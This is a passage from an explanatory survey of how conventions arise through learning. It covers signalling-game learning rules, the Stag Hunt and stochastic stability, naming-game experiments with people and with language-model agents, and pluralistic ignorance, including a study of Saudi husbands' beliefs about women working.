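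| Sequential reinforcement | Past successes, sorted by signal instead of by state | Proof that, if behaviour settles down, it settles on a signalling system |

**Forgetting.** The simplest way to forget is to remove balls after a failure, but no single penalty suits every game. In Barrett's four-state game, 78.1% of pairs succeeded without any penalty, and 99.2% succeeded when agents added one ball for each success and removed one ball for each failure. With eight states, where early failures are much more common, the same penalty was too harsh and lowered the share of pairs doing well from 40.6% to 18.5%. Adding two balls for a success and removing one for a failure raised that share to 88.8%.

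In *The Role of Forgetting in the Evolution and Learning of Language*, Barrett and Zollman (2008) tried a more psychological model in which old rewards fade and learners judge each new reward against what they are used to. Monkeys trained with bananas, for example, did worse at the same task when they were given lettuce, presumably because the lettuce disappointed them. With three states that occurred 80%, 10% and 10% of the time, learners who forgot 0.1% of their accumulated weights per round fell short of a 93% success rate in 36.4% of runs. With 1% forgetting, every run exceeded 93% and the average success rate was 98.6%. With 30% forgetting, the average fell to 93.7% because the learners were also forgetting the code.

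A simpler remedy than forgetting is to make the starting weights very small compared with the reward. The first success then almost fixes the choice, before a bad compromise can build up. Skyrms (2014), in *Learning to Signal with Two Kinds of Trial and Error*, reports that simulated learners with very small starting weights always found a signalling system.

**Win-stay rules.** An agent using win-stay/lose-randomize repeats its last choice if it succeeded and otherwise picks again at random. Barrett and Zollman proved that this rule eventually produces a signalling system for any number of states, however unequal their probabilities, provided there are as many signals and acts as states. If two states share a signal, the agents must fail in at least one of them, and the sender may then happen to pick an unused signal for it. Once every state has its own signal, the receiver can correct its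 wrong responses one at a time. Some such series of changes is possible from every starting point, so the agents eventually complete one, and then they never fail again.

That last step assumes that nobody makes mistakes. A single mistake makes both agents randomise, which can cause further failures and destroy a perfect code. But randomising is also essential. In the two-state game, agents who always switch after a failure go round in closed loops and never reach a signalling system unless they start in one.

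*Generalizing Lewis Signaling Games*, a thesis from the University of California, Irvine, studies this kind of rule with inertia, meaning that agents shift only after repeated failures. These agents reach a signalling system with probability one at every level of inertia and for every size of game, with one exception. In simulations, a moderate amount of inertia also speeds up learning.

**Probe-and-adjust** agents usually repeat what they did last time in the same situation. Occasionally one of them tries something else at random. It keeps the new choice if the reward is higher, returns to the old one if the reward is lower, and picks between them with equal probability if the rewards are the same.

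The coin toss gets the pair out of pooling. Suppose the sender always sends A and the receiver always does act 1. In state 2 the sender tries B. The receiver still does act 1, so the payoff is zero, as before, and the coin toss may lead the sender to keep B. The next time state 2 occurs, the receiver may try act 2 in response to B. This pays 1, so the receiver keeps it, and the pair now has a signalling system. Any later probe pays less, so they always return to it. Skyrms showed that the same reasoning works for any number of states, with equal or unequal probabilities, as long as there are enough signals.

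Because their memory is so short, the agents cannot learn how *often* an act succeeds. Given two slot machines that pay out 90% and 50% of the time, a probe-and-adjust learner plays the better one only 70% of the time in the long run, whereas an urn learner converges to always playing it. The same weakness appears in signalling games with too few signals. Suppose three states have probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and the two rarer ones share a signal. The receiver should respond to that signal with the act for the 0.3 state, which gives an average payoff of 0.8. But one lucky success with the act for the 0.2 state can make the receiver switch, which lowers the average to 0.7.

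**Sequential reinforcement.** In *Coordination Games with Sequential Stochastic Learning and Language Emergence* (2025), Shearer proposed a rule that still uses urns but gives the sender one for each signal, containing balls for the states. When a state occurs, the sender goes through the signals in a fixed order, draws a ball from each urn, and sends the first signal whose ball matches the state. If none matches, the sender stays silent. The receiver does the same with an urn for each act. Once the urn for signal A contains mostly balls for state 1, the sender rarely draws a match there in other states and usually moves on to the next signal. In ordinary urn learning, the sender has an urn for each state, so the signals it uses in state 1 don't affect the urn for state 2, and nothing prevents the two states from sharing a signal.

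Shearer says that agents converge to a signalling system for any number of states with any probabilities. The written proof, however, assumes that the probabilities of drawing each kind of ball settle at 0 or 1, and it gives full details only for two states. Simulations support the broader claim. In a five-state game where the rarest state occurred 1.3% of the time, 99.1% of 10,000 pairs had a better than 99.9% chance of success after ten million plays.

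Many artificial learners use gradient methods, which adjust the probabilities of choices to raise the expected payoff. Sahitaj, Tsikiridis and Bichler (2026), in *On the Convergence of First-Order Methods in Signaling Games*, studied these methods in a broader class of signalling games, where sender and receiver may want different things. They proved that two standard methods converge to any strict equilibrium in which each state has its own signal, if they start close enough to it. Signalling systems in Lewis games are equilibria of this kind, so the theorem suggests that a signalling system will survive small disturbances once gradient learners have nearly reached it. It doesn't show how likely they are to get that close. In experiments with two-state games, the methods also settled on pooling when pooling was a strict equilibrium.

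### People in the laboratory

In *David Lewis in the Lab*, Bruner, O'Connor and colleagues tested these predictions in 20 sessions with 12 students each. Each session had six senders and six receivers, and the computer paired them afresh in every round. The states and signals were symbols such as @ and %, which have no natural order or obvious match. After each round, the students learned only what had happened in their own pair. They were paid $7 for turning up, plus $4 for each success and $1 for each failure in two randomly chosen rounds of each 60-round game.

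| Game | Runs | Runs that reached a signalling system, or nearly did |
|---|---|---|
| Two states, equally likely | 4 | 4 |
| Two states, 70% and 30% | 8 | 7 |
| Two states, 90% and 10% | 8 | 4 |
| Three states, equally likely | 10 | 3 |

In the game with equally likely states, most students were following the same code by round 30. When one state occurred 70% of the time, seven of the eight groups succeeded, averaging about 90% correct in the last ten rounds. In the eighth, the receivers simply chose the common state. These results fit the theory well, although four or eight runs are too few to estimate how often each outcome occurs.

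The three-state results fit less well. Seven of the ten groups failed to reach a signalling system, compared with 9.6% of simulated pairs, and none of the seven settled into partial pooling. Their success rates were mostly above the one third expected by chance and still seemed to be rising when the game ended, so 60 rounds may have been too few.

Individual students also departed from the models. Even with two equally likely states, most groups did not reach a perfect signalling system. Students made occasional errors or briefly tried other strategies, and in some groups a few persisted with the wrong signal or act. One sender used the same signal in both states even though every receiver was distinguishing between the signals.

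The students differed most from the simulated learners in speed. Bruner and colleagues simulated groups of 12 urn learners, which needed 6,789 rounds on average to reach 95% of the best payoff with two equally likely states, and 43,993 with three. The students needed a few dozen rounds in the two-state game. Two unequally likely states were also harder than three equally likely ones for the simulated learners, but easier for the students. Bruner and colleagues suggest that people who already speak a language expect signals to mean something. If so, these experiments are weaker evidence about how the first signals arose, though they still show that people can create a new code without discussing it.

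People may also use a different rule. In a further experiment reported in *Generalizing Lewis Signaling Games*, people had too many or too few signals for the number of states, and some seemed to change their behaviour only after repeated failures, as in win-stay/lose-shift with inertia.

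## Learning by predicting what others will do

Urn learners repeat actions that have been rewarded, without predicting what others will do. People do make such predictions, and on Lewis's account their expectations about one another sustain a convention. Agents can form these expectations from a little past experience, without common knowledge, and two of them can settle on a convention within a few rounds. But if they occasionally make mistakes, they drift in the long run towards conventions that are safe to follow, even when a riskier one would be better for everyone.

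### Fictitious play

In fictitious play, each player counts how often the other has done each act and treats the shares as probabilities of what the other will do next. The player then chooses the act with the highest expected payoff, known as the best reply. *Learning Conventions in Multiagent Stochastic Domains using Likelihood Estimates* (Boutilier, 1996) gives the example of two agents who each go left or right and earn 1 if they end up in the same place. Each agent starts as if it had already seen the other go left once and right once. The table shows one way the first rounds could go, and each pair of counts lists left before right.

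| Round | A goes | B goes | A's counts of B | B's counts of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 1 | Left | Right | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |
| 2 | Right | Left | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| 3 | Left | Left | 3, 2 | 3, 2 |
| 4 | Left | Left | 4, 2 | 4, 2 |

In round 1, neither agent has a reason to prefer a side, so both choose at random. Suppose A goes left and B goes right. Each then expects the other to repeat its choice and switches sides to match, so they miss each other again. Each has now seen the other go left once and right once, so both choose at random again. This time they match, and they keep matching because each success strengthens the expectations that produced it. Since they have an even chance of matching at each tie, they fail twice on average before they coordinate, and only one pair in 32 is still failing after ten rounds.

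The random choice at ties is essential. If A always went left when undecided and B always went right, they would swap sides forever. Each would correctly believe that the other goes left half the time, but neither would ever earn anything.

Players using fictitious play also need to see each other's actions. If they see only the results, false beliefs can persist, and Boutilier notes that a run of bad luck can push a pair out of a convention they have reached.

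### The Stag Hunt

Left and right are equally good, so it doesn't matter which one the agents learn. In *The Stag Hunt* (2001), Skyrms assigns numerical payoffs to Rousseau's story, where it does matter which option they learn. Each hunter's payoff depends on what both hunters choose.

| | The other hunts stag | The other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt stag | 4 | 0 |
| Hunt hare | 3 | 3 |

The stag hunt has two strict Nash equilibria, one in which both hunters hunt stag and one in which both hunt hare. If the other hunter hunts stag with probability p, hunting stag yields 4p on average and hunting hare yields 3, so stag is better only if p is above ¾. A hunter who thinks the other is equally likely to do either expects 2 from stag and 3 from hare. Game theorists therefore call hare the risk-dominant equilibrium, although both hunters would be better off if both hunted stag. Skyrms points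 out that Hume's rowers are in the same position, since a man who rows alone wastes his effort.

Two players who learn by fictitious play and start with counts of 1 and 1 will both hunt hare in the first round. Each sees the other hunt hare, so they never switch to stag. To end up hunting stag, they would have to start out more than 75% confident that the other would hunt stag.

### Deliberating before acting

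Skyrms's *The Dynamics of Rational Deliberation* (1990) and Peter Vanderschraaf's *Learning and Coordination* (2001) study players who go through a similar process in their heads before they act. Each player starts with a provisional intention, expressed as a probability for each act, and knows the other's. Each then calculates which acts look better than their current intention and gives those acts more probability. Both can work out how the other's intention has changed, so they revise their beliefs and calculate again. The process can settle only at a Nash equilibrium.

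One of Skyrms's rules gives each act a new probability of

(old probability + gain) / (1 + sum of all gains)

An act's gain is how much its expected payoff exceeds that of the current intention, or zero if it doesn't. Suppose both hunters start out intending to hunt stag with probability 0.6. Stag then has an expected payoff of 2.4, hare 3, and the current intention 2.64. Hare's gain is 0.36, so the probability of stag falls to 0.6/1.36, or 0.44. It falls to 0.29 at the next step and continues towards zero. If the hunters had started at 0.8, the probability would have risen to 0.81 at the first step and continued towards 1.

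In Vanderschraaf's inductive deliberation, players update their beliefs by counting, much as in fictitious play. At every stage, each player works out the other's best reply and counts it as if they had observed it.

Deliberation can bring two people to a convention before either has done anything. However, they need to know each other's starting beliefs and way of reasoning, which brings back much of the common knowledge that Skyrms wanted to do without. The result also depends on whether their starting beliefs are above or below ¾, and deliberation doesn't explain where those beliefs came from.

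### Adaptive play and rare mistakes

In *The Evolution of Conventions* (1993), the economist H. Peyton Young modelled what happens when many people play a game, each knows only a little about the past, and everyone sometimes makes mistakes. His model is called adaptive play. Suppose that hunters from an eastern village hunt with hunters from a western one. Each hunt goes as follows.

1. One hunter from each village, chosen at random, takes part.
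2. Each asks what hunters from the other village did in 5 of the last 10 hunts, also chosen at random.
3. Each makes a best reply to that sample.
4. With a small probability ε, a hunter makes a mistake or experiments, and acts at random instead.

The new hunt then enters the village memory and the oldest one drops out. A hunter who hears of four stag hunts out of five expects a payoff of 3.2 from hunting stag, and does so. With three out of five, the expected payoff is 2.4, so the hunter hunts hare.

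Young showed that if hunters make no mistakes and their samples are small enough compared with the memory, the population eventually settles on one convention and stays there. Random sampling keeps hunters from getting stuck in a cycle of choices, as breaking ties at random does in fictitious play.

If hunters sometimes make mistakes, no convention lasts forever. Suppose everybody hunts stag, and two eastern hunters in a row go after hare by mistake. A western hunter who hears of both has a sample with only three stags, so he hunts hare. If the next few western hunters also hear of both and hunt hare, eastern hunters begin to hear of those hares and switch as well. Hare can then take over without any further mistakes. Switching from hare to stag takes four mistakes, because a hunter has to hear of at least four stags before he hunts stag.

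If mistakes happen about 1% of the time, the chance of two in a row is roughly one in 10,000, and the chance of four in a row is one in 100 million. The population therefore leaves stag far more easily than it leaves hare. This difference grows as mistakes become rarer, and in the limit the population spends nearly all its time hunting hare, which makes hare the stochastically stable convention. The same reasoning applies to a larger sample of s hunts, where leaving stag takes about s/4 mistakes and leaving hare about 3s/4.

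With more than two conventions, one has to count the mistakes along whole routes from one convention to another. For each convention, Young's method finds the set of routes leading to it from all the others that requires the fewest mistakes in total. The convention with the lowest total is stochastically stable. In two-by-two coordination games this is always the risk-dominant convention, but in larger games it may not be.

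Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob reached the same conclusion in 1993 with a model in which people respond to what the whole population is currently doing, without considering where it is heading, and sometimes experiment. Mailath (1998) wrote in *Do People Play Nash Equilibrium?* that members of such a community "are myopically groping toward maximizing behavior".

In this version of the Stag Hunt, stag would be risk dominant if a shared stag paid more than 6, because a hunter with no idea what the other would do should then hunt stag. Rare mistakes therefore favour hare only when a shared stag pays less than twice as much as hare, so hunters who settle on hare lose less than half of what they could earn.

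Mistakes lead to good conventions more readily in signalling games with common interests than in the stag hunt. In Fox and colleagues' model, rare mutations favour the most efficient languages because trying out an unused signal doesn't lower an agent's payoff, whereas the first person to hunt stag among hare hunters gives up a guaranteed payoff of 3. When two signalling systems are equally good, as in the smallest Lewis game, leaving either is equally hard, so mistakes favour neither.

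### How long is the long run?

These results could be irrelevant if the long run takes too long. If 100 hunters each respond to what the whole population did last time, about 25 of them have to make a mistake at once to leave the stag convention. If each errs 1% of the time, the chance of this in any round is about one in 10²⁷. At one round per second, the wait would be about two billion times the age of the universe, and the move from hare to stag would take vastly longer. In practice, a population that starts with stag will keep hunting stag. Ellison (1993), in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, concluded that history largely determines what such a population does.

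But most people deal mainly with a few neighbours, and the waiting time can then be short. Suppose the 100 hunters stand in a circle and each hunts with the two people next to them, choosing the same act for both. Everyone hunts stag until two adjacent hunters switch to hare by mistake. Each of them now has one neighbour who hunts hare, so stag would average 2, less than hare, and they stick with hare. The hunters on either side of the pair face the same choice and switch too. Hare spreads by one hunter in each direction per round and covers the circle in 49 rounds. Some adjacent pair will make this mistake about once every hundred rounds. A group of stag hunters in a circle of hare hunters shrinks in the same way, because the hunters at its ends always have a neighbour who hunts hare.

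As Ellison showed, local interaction answers the objection about waiting times, but it does so by bringing about the worse outcome sooner. Skyrms concluded that a small, close-knit group can lose a good social arrangement very quickly.

He also found ways for a group to switch from hunting hare to hunting stag. In one, everybody hunts only with a central figure, the Huntsman, who reconsiders his strategy much less often than the others. If he happens to switch to stag, the rest probably follow within two rounds. They follow just as readily if he switches back, so in the long run the group spends about half its time on each.

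In another model, by Skyrms and Robin Pemantle, hunters learn whom to hunt with. Stag hunters soon find each other and earn 4, while hare hunters earn 3. If hunters occasionally copy whoever is doing best, and change partners much faster than they change strategies, stag hunting gradually takes over. If they instead choose the best reply to what their last partner did, the group splits into stag hunters and hare hunters who never meet. If strategies change too fast for stag hunters to find each other, everyone usually ends up hunting hare.

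So the prediction that people will settle for hare depends on assumptions about whom they meet and how they revise their choices. Skyrms mentions experiments in which people hunted stag despite the risk, which also suggests that the simplest models underestimate how often people cooperate.

### Naming games with people

In a naming game, many conventions are equally good, unlike in the Stag Hunt, which has a safe convention and a good one. Centola and Baronchelli (2015), in *The Spontaneous Emergence of Conventions*, recruited people online and showed everyone in a group the same picture of a face. In each round, pairs of players proposed names for it at the same time. Each player gained $0.50 if the names matched and lost $0.25 if they didn't, but balances could not fall below zero. Players saw only their partner's choice and did not know how many others were playing.

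In some groups of 24, each person could meet only four others, either their neighbours on a ring or four people linked to them at random. Some ring groups reached a success rate of 50% by round 4. Progress then slowed because clusters had settled on different names. After 25 rounds the success rate was still no higher than 75%, and on average only a third of the group used the most popular name.

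Groups in which anyone could meet anyone did worse at first, since people rarely met the same partner twice. But no cluster of players could hold on to a name of its own, and one name had spread to over 60% of players by round 12 and to everyone by rounds 20 to 22. Groups of 48 gave the same results, and a fully mixed group of 96 took about as long to agree.

Neighbourhoods slowed agreement here, though they speed up the spread of hare in Ellison's model. Centola and Baronchelli attribute the difference to payoffs. A stag hunter at a border with hare hunters always has reason to switch, whereas at a border between two equally good names, neither side has more reason to give way.

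In a survey after the game, all respondents from the fully mixed groups could identify the winning name, but none knew how many people were using it. This is good evidence that a convention can arise without common knowledge among its followers. But the players, like the students in Bruner and colleagues' experiments, already had a language, so the result is weaker evidence about the first conventions.

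More information may not help learners settle on a convention. In *Experimental emergence of conventions in human dyads* (2026), Mohan and Biro had pairs of people play a colour-matching game that researchers had earlier given to baboons. Each pair developed an arbitrary ranking of the colours and used it to choose whenever two colours appeared together. Pairs given more information took longer to develop these conventions.

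### Naming games with language models

Large language models are AI systems that learn to predict text. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had groups of 24 copies of the same model play a naming game. They tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three versions of Meta's Llama. In every interaction, two agents each picked one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent's prompt listed its last five interactions but did not mention that the agent belonged to a larger group.

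All four models reached a consensus, and all but the oldest, Llama 2, reached it by about round 15. Groups of up to 200 agents also agreed on a letter, as did groups that could choose from the whole alphabet. Later models show the same tendency. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) compared models with a classical naming game, in which simple simulated agents need a median of 2,076 interactions to agree. Every model that reached agreement was at least twice as fast, and the fastest was 28 times as fast.

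Flint Ashery and colleagues also found that the groups preferred some letters to others, even where individual agents started without a preference. They traced how this happened in Llama 3.1 with two letters, Q and M. In their first interaction, agents chose M 50.8% of the time, consistent with chance. The agents then nearly always repeated their letter after a success and switched to their partner's after a failure. Up to this point they behaved almost exactly like fictitious players.

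The bias appeared in the third interaction, among agents who had seen one partner choose Q and another choose M. After seeing one of each, an agent using fictitious play would be undecided between Q and M.

| First interaction | Second interaction | Letter seen last | How often the agent then chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Played Q, saw Q | Played Q, saw M | M | 93.6% |
| Played M, saw M | Played M, saw Q | Q | 84.1% |
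| Played M, saw Q | Played Q, saw M | M | 84.8% |
| Played Q, saw M | Played M, saw Q | Q | 45.1% |

The last two histories are the same except that M and Q are swapped, yet agents copied M much more readily than Q. M therefore appeared in more successful matches, which made agents more likely to use it again, and it usually became the convention. Testing single agents with no history would not have revealed this difference in copying.

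The bias didn't lower the agents' payoffs, since every letter earned the same. But it means a group's choice can depend on biases in how its members respond to experience, as well as on payoffs and luck. In mixed populations, some members' biases have more influence than others'. *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) reports that in naming games between stronger and weaker models in seven model families, the stronger model's convention took over. Language models tend to repeat whichever name is most common in their memory, and larger models do so more consistently.

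### Did the models already know the answer?

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, raised two objections. The first is that the simulation code makes agents keep the last matching word, which biases later rounds towards that word. The second is that language models may simply be reproducing the research on coordination games in their training data. They showed the game's rules to 14 models, ten times each. Most models identified it as a coordination game and recommended that a player repeat a successful choice. Fewer correctly predicted that the group would converge.

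In their *Reply* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues answered that the update rule is a standard part of the naming game and acts only within pairs. Different pairs can match on different words, so it remains to explain how the whole group agrees. They also asked several models whether they were playing against one person or a population, and every answer was one person. An agent that took this advice literally and stuck to its first successful letter would *prevent* a general consensus. Nor can textbook knowledge easily explain why different models favour different letters, or why Llama 3.1 groups sometimes abandoned an established letter for another without any outside pressure. (A committed minority can also overturn a convention.)

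The reply is convincing about the collective bias, which the models could not have copied from the literature, but less convincing about the origin of the agents' behaviour. Models may well have learned from human writing to repeat a success and adapt after a failure, and Flint Ashery and colleagues accept that this is possible. The experiments therefore show that such habits are enough to produce a convention across a group, but not that agents would acquire them without any human example. Barrie and Törnberg note that experiments on people have a similar problem, since economics students are more likely than others to reach equilibrium in coordination games.

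A further objection is that language models do not care about the points. Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026), in *Same Method, Different Task*, argue that a system trained to predict text can describe cooperation and conflict but has no interests of its own. In a pilot with 540 agents, they gave some a reserve of resources and permanently removed any agent whose reserve ran out. In two of three model families, this changed the strategies that agents described. But no agent in any group adopted a free rider's strategy, whereas roughly 30% of people do in comparable experiments. Downes and colleagues acknowledge that the pilot is weak evidence, because one agent's withdrawals did not affect the others and there was nothing to free-ride on.

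*In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) proposes a more direct test for social norms, which is to remove the agents' ability to reward or punish one another and see whether the pattern disappears. Part of the answer is already known for naming games. In *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (2026), 24 copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, came to favour one label over the others even though matching earned them nothing. Language models can therefore converge without earning points, and their agreement in a naming game is not evidence that coordination is their goal.

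The lack of stakes matters less in a naming game than in other games, because an agent that merely continues the pattern it sees will act much like one that wants to match. In the Stag Hunt, people choose hare because they fear ending up with nothing. An agent with nothing to lose may not have that fear, so language models' agreement on a letter is weak evidence about whether they would settle for the safe convention or the better one.

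## Conventions kept alive by mistaken beliefs

Hunters who settle for hare predict one another correctly, but they do badly because nobody wants to hunt stag alone. Learners can also get stuck in a bad convention because their predictions are wrong, if following the convention keeps them from finding out. They may be wrong about how others would respond to an act that nobody tries, or about what others privately think.

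### Acts that nobody tries

In a self-confirming equilibrium, everyone does what is best given their beliefs, and nothing they observe contradicts those beliefs. Their beliefs about the results of acts nobody tries can still be false. So, unlike in a Nash equilibrium, someone might gain by acting differently and not know it. Pierpaolo Battigalli described the idea in 1987 under another name, and Drew Fudenberg and David Levine introduced it independently in 1993. The less people observe, the more false beliefs can survive (*Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, 2026). Risk aversion also helps false beliefs survive, because cautious people prefer acts whose results they already know.

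Fudenberg and He (2017), in *Learning and Type Compatibility in Signaling Games*, give an example that can be told as a story about job applications. Half of all workers are suited to a job. Workers know whether they are suited, but the employer doesn't. Applying is the signal. If a worker doesn't apply, both the worker and the employer get 0. The table shows the payoffs if a worker applies, with the worker's payoff first.

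| | Employer hires | Employer refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Suited worker applies | 2, 2 | −2, 0 |
| Unsuited worker applies | 1, −1 | −3, 0 |

If a share p of applicants is suited, hiring earns the employer 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1 on average. Hiring is therefore worthwhile if more than a third of applicants are suited.

Suppose no workers apply because they all expect to be refused. If the employer would hire them, the workers are wrong, and a single application would prove it. This outcome is a self-confirming equilibrium but not a Nash equilibrium.

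Now suppose the employer thinks only a quarter of applicants would be suited, and really would refuse them. The workers are then right to stay away, so this is a Nash equilibrium. But the employer has no evidence about applicants, because nobody has ever applied. If everybody applied, half would be suited, and hiring them all would benefit the employer and both types of worker.

### What patient learners find out

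Fudenberg and He follow one employer, one suited worker and one unsuited worker over many rounds. In one version, both workers initially think they have a 48% chance of being hired. The employer initially expects the suited worker to apply a quarter of the time and the unsuited worker to apply three quarters of the time.

At those odds, even the suited worker would lose about 0.1 on average by applying. If the workers care only about the current round, neither applies, so they learn nothing and never start applying. The employer learns nothing useful either, because each round without applications lowers its estimates for both workers in the same proportion. It still thinks that an applicant would have a one in four chance of being suited.

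The outcome changes if the workers are patient enough to value a payoff in the next round at 92% of the same payoff now. The suited worker then applies in round 1, because getting the job would bring payoffs in later rounds too. The employer refuses, but it has now seen an application from the suited worker and none from the unsuited one, which raises its estimate from 25% to 40%. When the suited worker applies again in round 2, the employer hires, and it keeps hiring from then on. The unsuited worker never applies, so he never discovers that the employer would hire him too.

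The result doesn't depend on these particular numbers. A suited worker gains 1 more from applying than an unsuited one, however the employer responds, and so gives up applying later. If the suited worker is patient enough, the employer sees enough applications to learn that applicants are reasonably likely to be suited. Random mistakes, like those in Young's adaptive play, could also produce an occasional application, but suited workers would not make them more often than unsuited ones.

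Fudenberg and He proved a general version for large populations in which people meet at random, live a long time and learn mainly from their own experience. Sender type A is more compatible with a signal than type B if the signal is strictly the best for A whenever it is at least as good as any other for B. Patient senders of type A try the signal at least as often as those of type B, so receivers have no reason to treat it as evidence of type B.

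The theorem rules out a well-known equilibrium in a game by In-Koo Cho and David Kreps. A strong or weak person chooses beer or quiche for breakfast, and an onlooker then decides whether to pick a fight. Strong people prefer beer and weak people prefer quiche, but both care more about avoiding a fight. In one equilibrium everyone eats quiche, because an onlooker would take beer as a sign of weakness and pick a fight. Patient learners would not keep this up, since strong people would try beer more often than weak ones. In the usual version, where most people are strong, another equilibrium remains, in which everyone drinks beer and the onlooker learns nothing from it.

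Experimentation thus removes some mistaken beliefs but does not guarantee an informative signal. It does not correct these beliefs if people are impatient, and the theorem does not restrict receivers' beliefs about a signal if neither type is more compatible with it. *Payoff Information and Learning in Signaling Games* (2017) gives conditions under which an equilibrium can arise from patient learning, and in some games more than one equilibrium meets the necessary conditions. Fudenberg and Levine had earlier found that in games with more stages, even patient players may not experiment enough to correct every false belief about moves they never reach.

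### Norms that most people privately reject

Someone who experiments by breaking a norm learns how others respond, but not necessarily what they think. People may express disapproval even if they would also like to break the norm. In what psychologists call pluralistic ignorance, most people privately reject a norm but comply because they mistakenly believe that most others accept it. Since everyone sees the others complying, nobody sees evidence against this belief. In 1968, for example, most white Americans substantially overestimated how many other whites supported racial segregation.

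In Cristina Bicchieri's account, a norm depends on people's expectations about what others do and what others think one should do, both of which can be false. People can fairly easily check what others do, but not what they think, because those who fear disapproval tend to keep their opinions to themselves.

In *The Great Illusion* (2015), first published in 1999, Bicchieri and Yoshitaka Fukui applied this idea to norms that persist even though people dislike them, including discrimination, revenge and the bribery of officials. They drew on the theory of informational cascades, in which people infer what others think from what others do, and then copy them.

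To see how a cascade can start, suppose people decide one after another, in public, whether to follow a practice. Each privately likes or dislikes it but wants above all to side with the majority. At first they think it equally likely that two thirds of people like the practice and that two thirds dislike it. When the evidence is evenly balanced, they follow their own taste.

In fact, two thirds dislike it. But if the first two people happen to like it, both follow it. The third dislikes it, but she has seen two people who apparently like it and knows of only one, herself, who doesn't, so she concludes that the majority probably likes it and follows it too. Everybody after her does the same, for the same reason. If the first two choose differently, their choices cancel out and the process starts again with the third. The chance that the first two both like the practice is 1/9, and the chance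 that both dislike it is 4/9. The population therefore adopts a practice that most of its members dislike one time in five.

Neill's *Cascade Effects in Heterogeneous Populations* models people who gain from following an established norm and have to infer others' preferences from their behaviour. Here too, most people can end up choosing what they like less because they mistakenly believe they are following the majority.

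In the example, the cascade depends on the tastes of two people. If everyone realised this, two public admissions of dislike would be enough to cancel the evidence. But if people assume that everyone who complies is sincere, each new follower will make the practice seem more popular.

A bad norm might survive even without such mistakes. Everyone may know that it is unpopular but not want to be the first to break it, much as a hunter may not want to be the first to go after a stag. In *'Everybody's doing it'*, Smerdon, Offerman and Gneezy (2025) tested this explanation against pluralistic ignorance in a laboratory experiment and found clear support for the latter. Outside the laboratory, researchers have to find out what people really think and then see whether telling others changes anything.

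### Husbands in Riyadh

*Misperceived Social Norms* (Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2020) did this in Saudi Arabia, where fewer than 15% of women aged 15 and over had jobs in 2017. Husbands there commonly have the final say on whether their wives work. In October 2017, 500 married men aged 18 to 35, all with at least some college education, came to sessions of about 30 at a hotel in Riyadh. The men in each session came from the same area of the city and, on average, knew about half of the others in the room.

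In an anonymous survey on their phones, the men said whether they agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. They then guessed how many others in their session agreed, with a $20 gift card for the best guess. 87% agreed, but the average guess was 63%. Nearly three quarters of the men underestimated support in their session.

Bursztyn and colleagues then showed a randomly chosen half of the men how many in their session had actually agreed. Every man next chose between a $5 gift card and signing his wife up for a service that would send her job advertisements. Three to five months later, interviewers phoned the men to ask what their wives had done since. The table shows the results. Only the first row was measured on the day of the session.

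| Outcome | Men not told | Men told |
|---|---|---|
| Signed wife up for the job service | 23.5% | 32.0% |
| Wife had applied for a job outside the home | 5.8% | 16.2% |
| Wife had had an interview for such a job | 1.1% | 5.8% |
| Wife was working outside the home | 7.4% | 9.4% |
| Would sign wife up for driving lessons | 65.3% | 76.4% |
| Average guess of neighbours' support for women working | 43.9% | 56.6% |

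All the differences are statistically significant except the one for employment, which the study was too small to measure well. The rise in sign-ups came from the men who had underestimated support, whose rate rose from 21.4% to 33.5%. Among the rest, the rate fell slightly, from 30.9% to 28.2%. This is the pattern one would expect if the men had feared other men's disapproval, but the difference in effect between the two groups was not statistically significant. The later results are less certain because they cover only 381 of the men and rely on husbands' reports about their wives.

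The men might have claimed to support women's work only because they thought it was the right answer. To test this, Bursztyn and colleagues surveyed about 1,500 married men across the country online. Asked directly, 82% of one group said they supported it. Other men saw a list of policies and reported only how many they supported, so nobody could tell which ones. Comparing answers for lists with and without women's work put support at 80%, so few men seem to have been pretending. In another survey, many men said they rarely discussed the subject with male friends and relatives, and those men misjudged opinion the most.

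The norm depended on what men believed about other men, but much of the harm fell on the wives. If the follow-up figures are right, about another one in ten wives would have applied for a job if their husbands had known what their neighbours thought. The husbands didn't benefit either, since most of them didn't object to women working.

Women also respond to receiving this information themselves. A Saudi survey company offered about 300 women a day's work, either telephoning people from home or interviewing them in shopping malls for 20% more pay. Among women who heard nothing about men's opinions, 18% chose the malls. The share was 15 percentage points higher among women who learned that 82% of young married men supported women working outside the home. More of them also turned up to do the job.

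### Is the mistake common elsewhere?

*How Are Gender Norms Perceived?* (Bursztyn, Cappelen and colleagues, 2024) is based on interviews with 66,214 people in 60 countries. In every country, most men and most women thought women should be free to work outside the home, and people underestimated this support, especially men's support. In Turkey and Tanzania, more than 80% of men were in favour, but people believed most men were not. The main causes were that people overestimated whichever view was less common and exaggerated the differences between men and women.

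The same tendencies can also make a policy seem more popular than it is. Canadians thought almost 70% of women wanted employers to give women priority for leadership positions, when only a minority did.

In some places, people judge each other's opinions more accurately. Iversen, Barooah and colleagues (2026), in *Intricate Dawn or Window for Rapid, Transformative Change?*, studied 903 households in rural Bangladesh, where people were much less willing to approve of women working outside the home. Misjudgements were common but small on average, and arose mainly because people assumed that others shared their own opinion. Iversen and colleagues concluded that cheaply correcting beliefs would not be an effective policy there. If most people support a restrictive norm, telling them so is unlikely to weaken it.

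Even in Saudi Arabia, some of the beliefs about other people's views that keep women at home are accurate. Alkhuzam, Incekara-Hafalir and Wang (2023), in *A Family of Norms*, surveyed 477 students at a university in Riyadh. These students also underestimated support for women working, but 86% of the men and 77% of the women thought that family life suffers when a mother has a full-time job, and they did not overestimate how common this view was. Telling them how many of their peers supported women working had a negative effect on one related belief and no effect on others. A man who thinks women should be allowed to work may therefore still have his own reasons for not wanting his wife to.

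### Weaker corrections

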